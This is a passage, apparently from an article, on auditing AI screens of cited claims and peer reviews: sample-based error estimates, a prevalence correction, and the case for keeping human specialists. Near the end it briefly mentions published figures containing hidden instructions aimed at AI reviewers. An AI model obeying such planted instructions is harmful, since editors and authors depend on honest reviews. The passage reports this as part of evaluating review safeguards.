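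Finally, the specialist audits a random sample of the claims that passed, because checking only the flagged claims wouldn't show what the screen missed. Suppose an AI has written 1,000 claims with citations, and 200 of them are unsupported. A screen that catches 90 percent of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 30 percent of the supported ones, rates similar to those of Leung's judges, will flag 180 unsupported claims and 240 supported ones. The specialist reads these 420 and confirms the 180. The other 580 pass, including 20 unsupported claims that the specialist doesn't yet know about.

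The specialist now checks 100 of the 580 at random and finds 3 bad ones. That suggests about 17 among the 580, though the Wilson formula gives a range of roughly 6 to 49. The screen therefore caught about 180 of 197 bad claims, or 91 percent, with a plausible range of 79 to 97 percent. The specialist has read 520 claims instead of 1,000. Even if the sample had contained no bad claims, up to about 3 percent of the claims that passed could still be bad.

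It is best to mix the sampled claims with flagged ones, unlabeled, so that the specialist doesn't check those that passed less carefully. The specialist will still miss some errors, so a second person should recheck part of the sample. A new model or a new subject requires a new audit, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

Once the error rates are known, they can also correct the raw results of later screens. If a screen catches a share *s* of bad claims and wrongly flags a share *f* of good ones, the true share of bad claims is

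(share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, this is (0.42 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 20 percent, although the screen flagged 42 percent. Kim and colleagues used the equivalent Rogan–Gladen correction for the overlap between reviewers.

### How much to automate

Supporters of wider automation can argue that without it, there is usually no check at all. Most reviewers in Xu's survey didn't check references thoroughly, and few people have time to read a paper's code. In Kim's study, each scientist took more than four hours on average to assess one paper's reviews, while AI referees in the 936-study project wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. At that price, even a mediocre screen is useful if people treat its output as a list of things to check. Authors and committee members at AAAI-26 also found the AI reviews useful and preferred them to human ones in some respects,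 such as technical accuracy.

Models will probably improve, but Kim's follow-up benchmark suggests that newer models aren't always better reviewers. Its score combines the share of a model's criticisms that are fully positive with the share of good human criticisms that the model also raises. GPT-5.4 scored 41.4, below the older GPT-5.2's 47.4, because it raised fewer of the human criticisms. An AI judge did the scoring, so small differences mean little.

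The case for keeping specialists is strongest where computation alone can't settle a check. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) observes that verification takes almost no resources in mathematics and program search, but that each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Someone has to choose which tests to run, and automated judges agreed only weakly with scientists about which ideas were promising. People can also manipulate automated reviewers. Torres notes that Retraction Watch has found published figures with hidden instructions meant to influence AI reviewers.

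A specialist who is less accurate than the software can still be worth keeping, because they can catch errors that it misses. In the earlier example, three models together missed 26 of 100 errors, nearly all of a kind that no model notices. A person who caught only half of those 26 would reduce the number missed to 13, which no number of similar models could do. If regular audits keep finding almost nothing that the software missed on a task, as may soon happen with looking up references, specialists can spend their time on interpretation instead.
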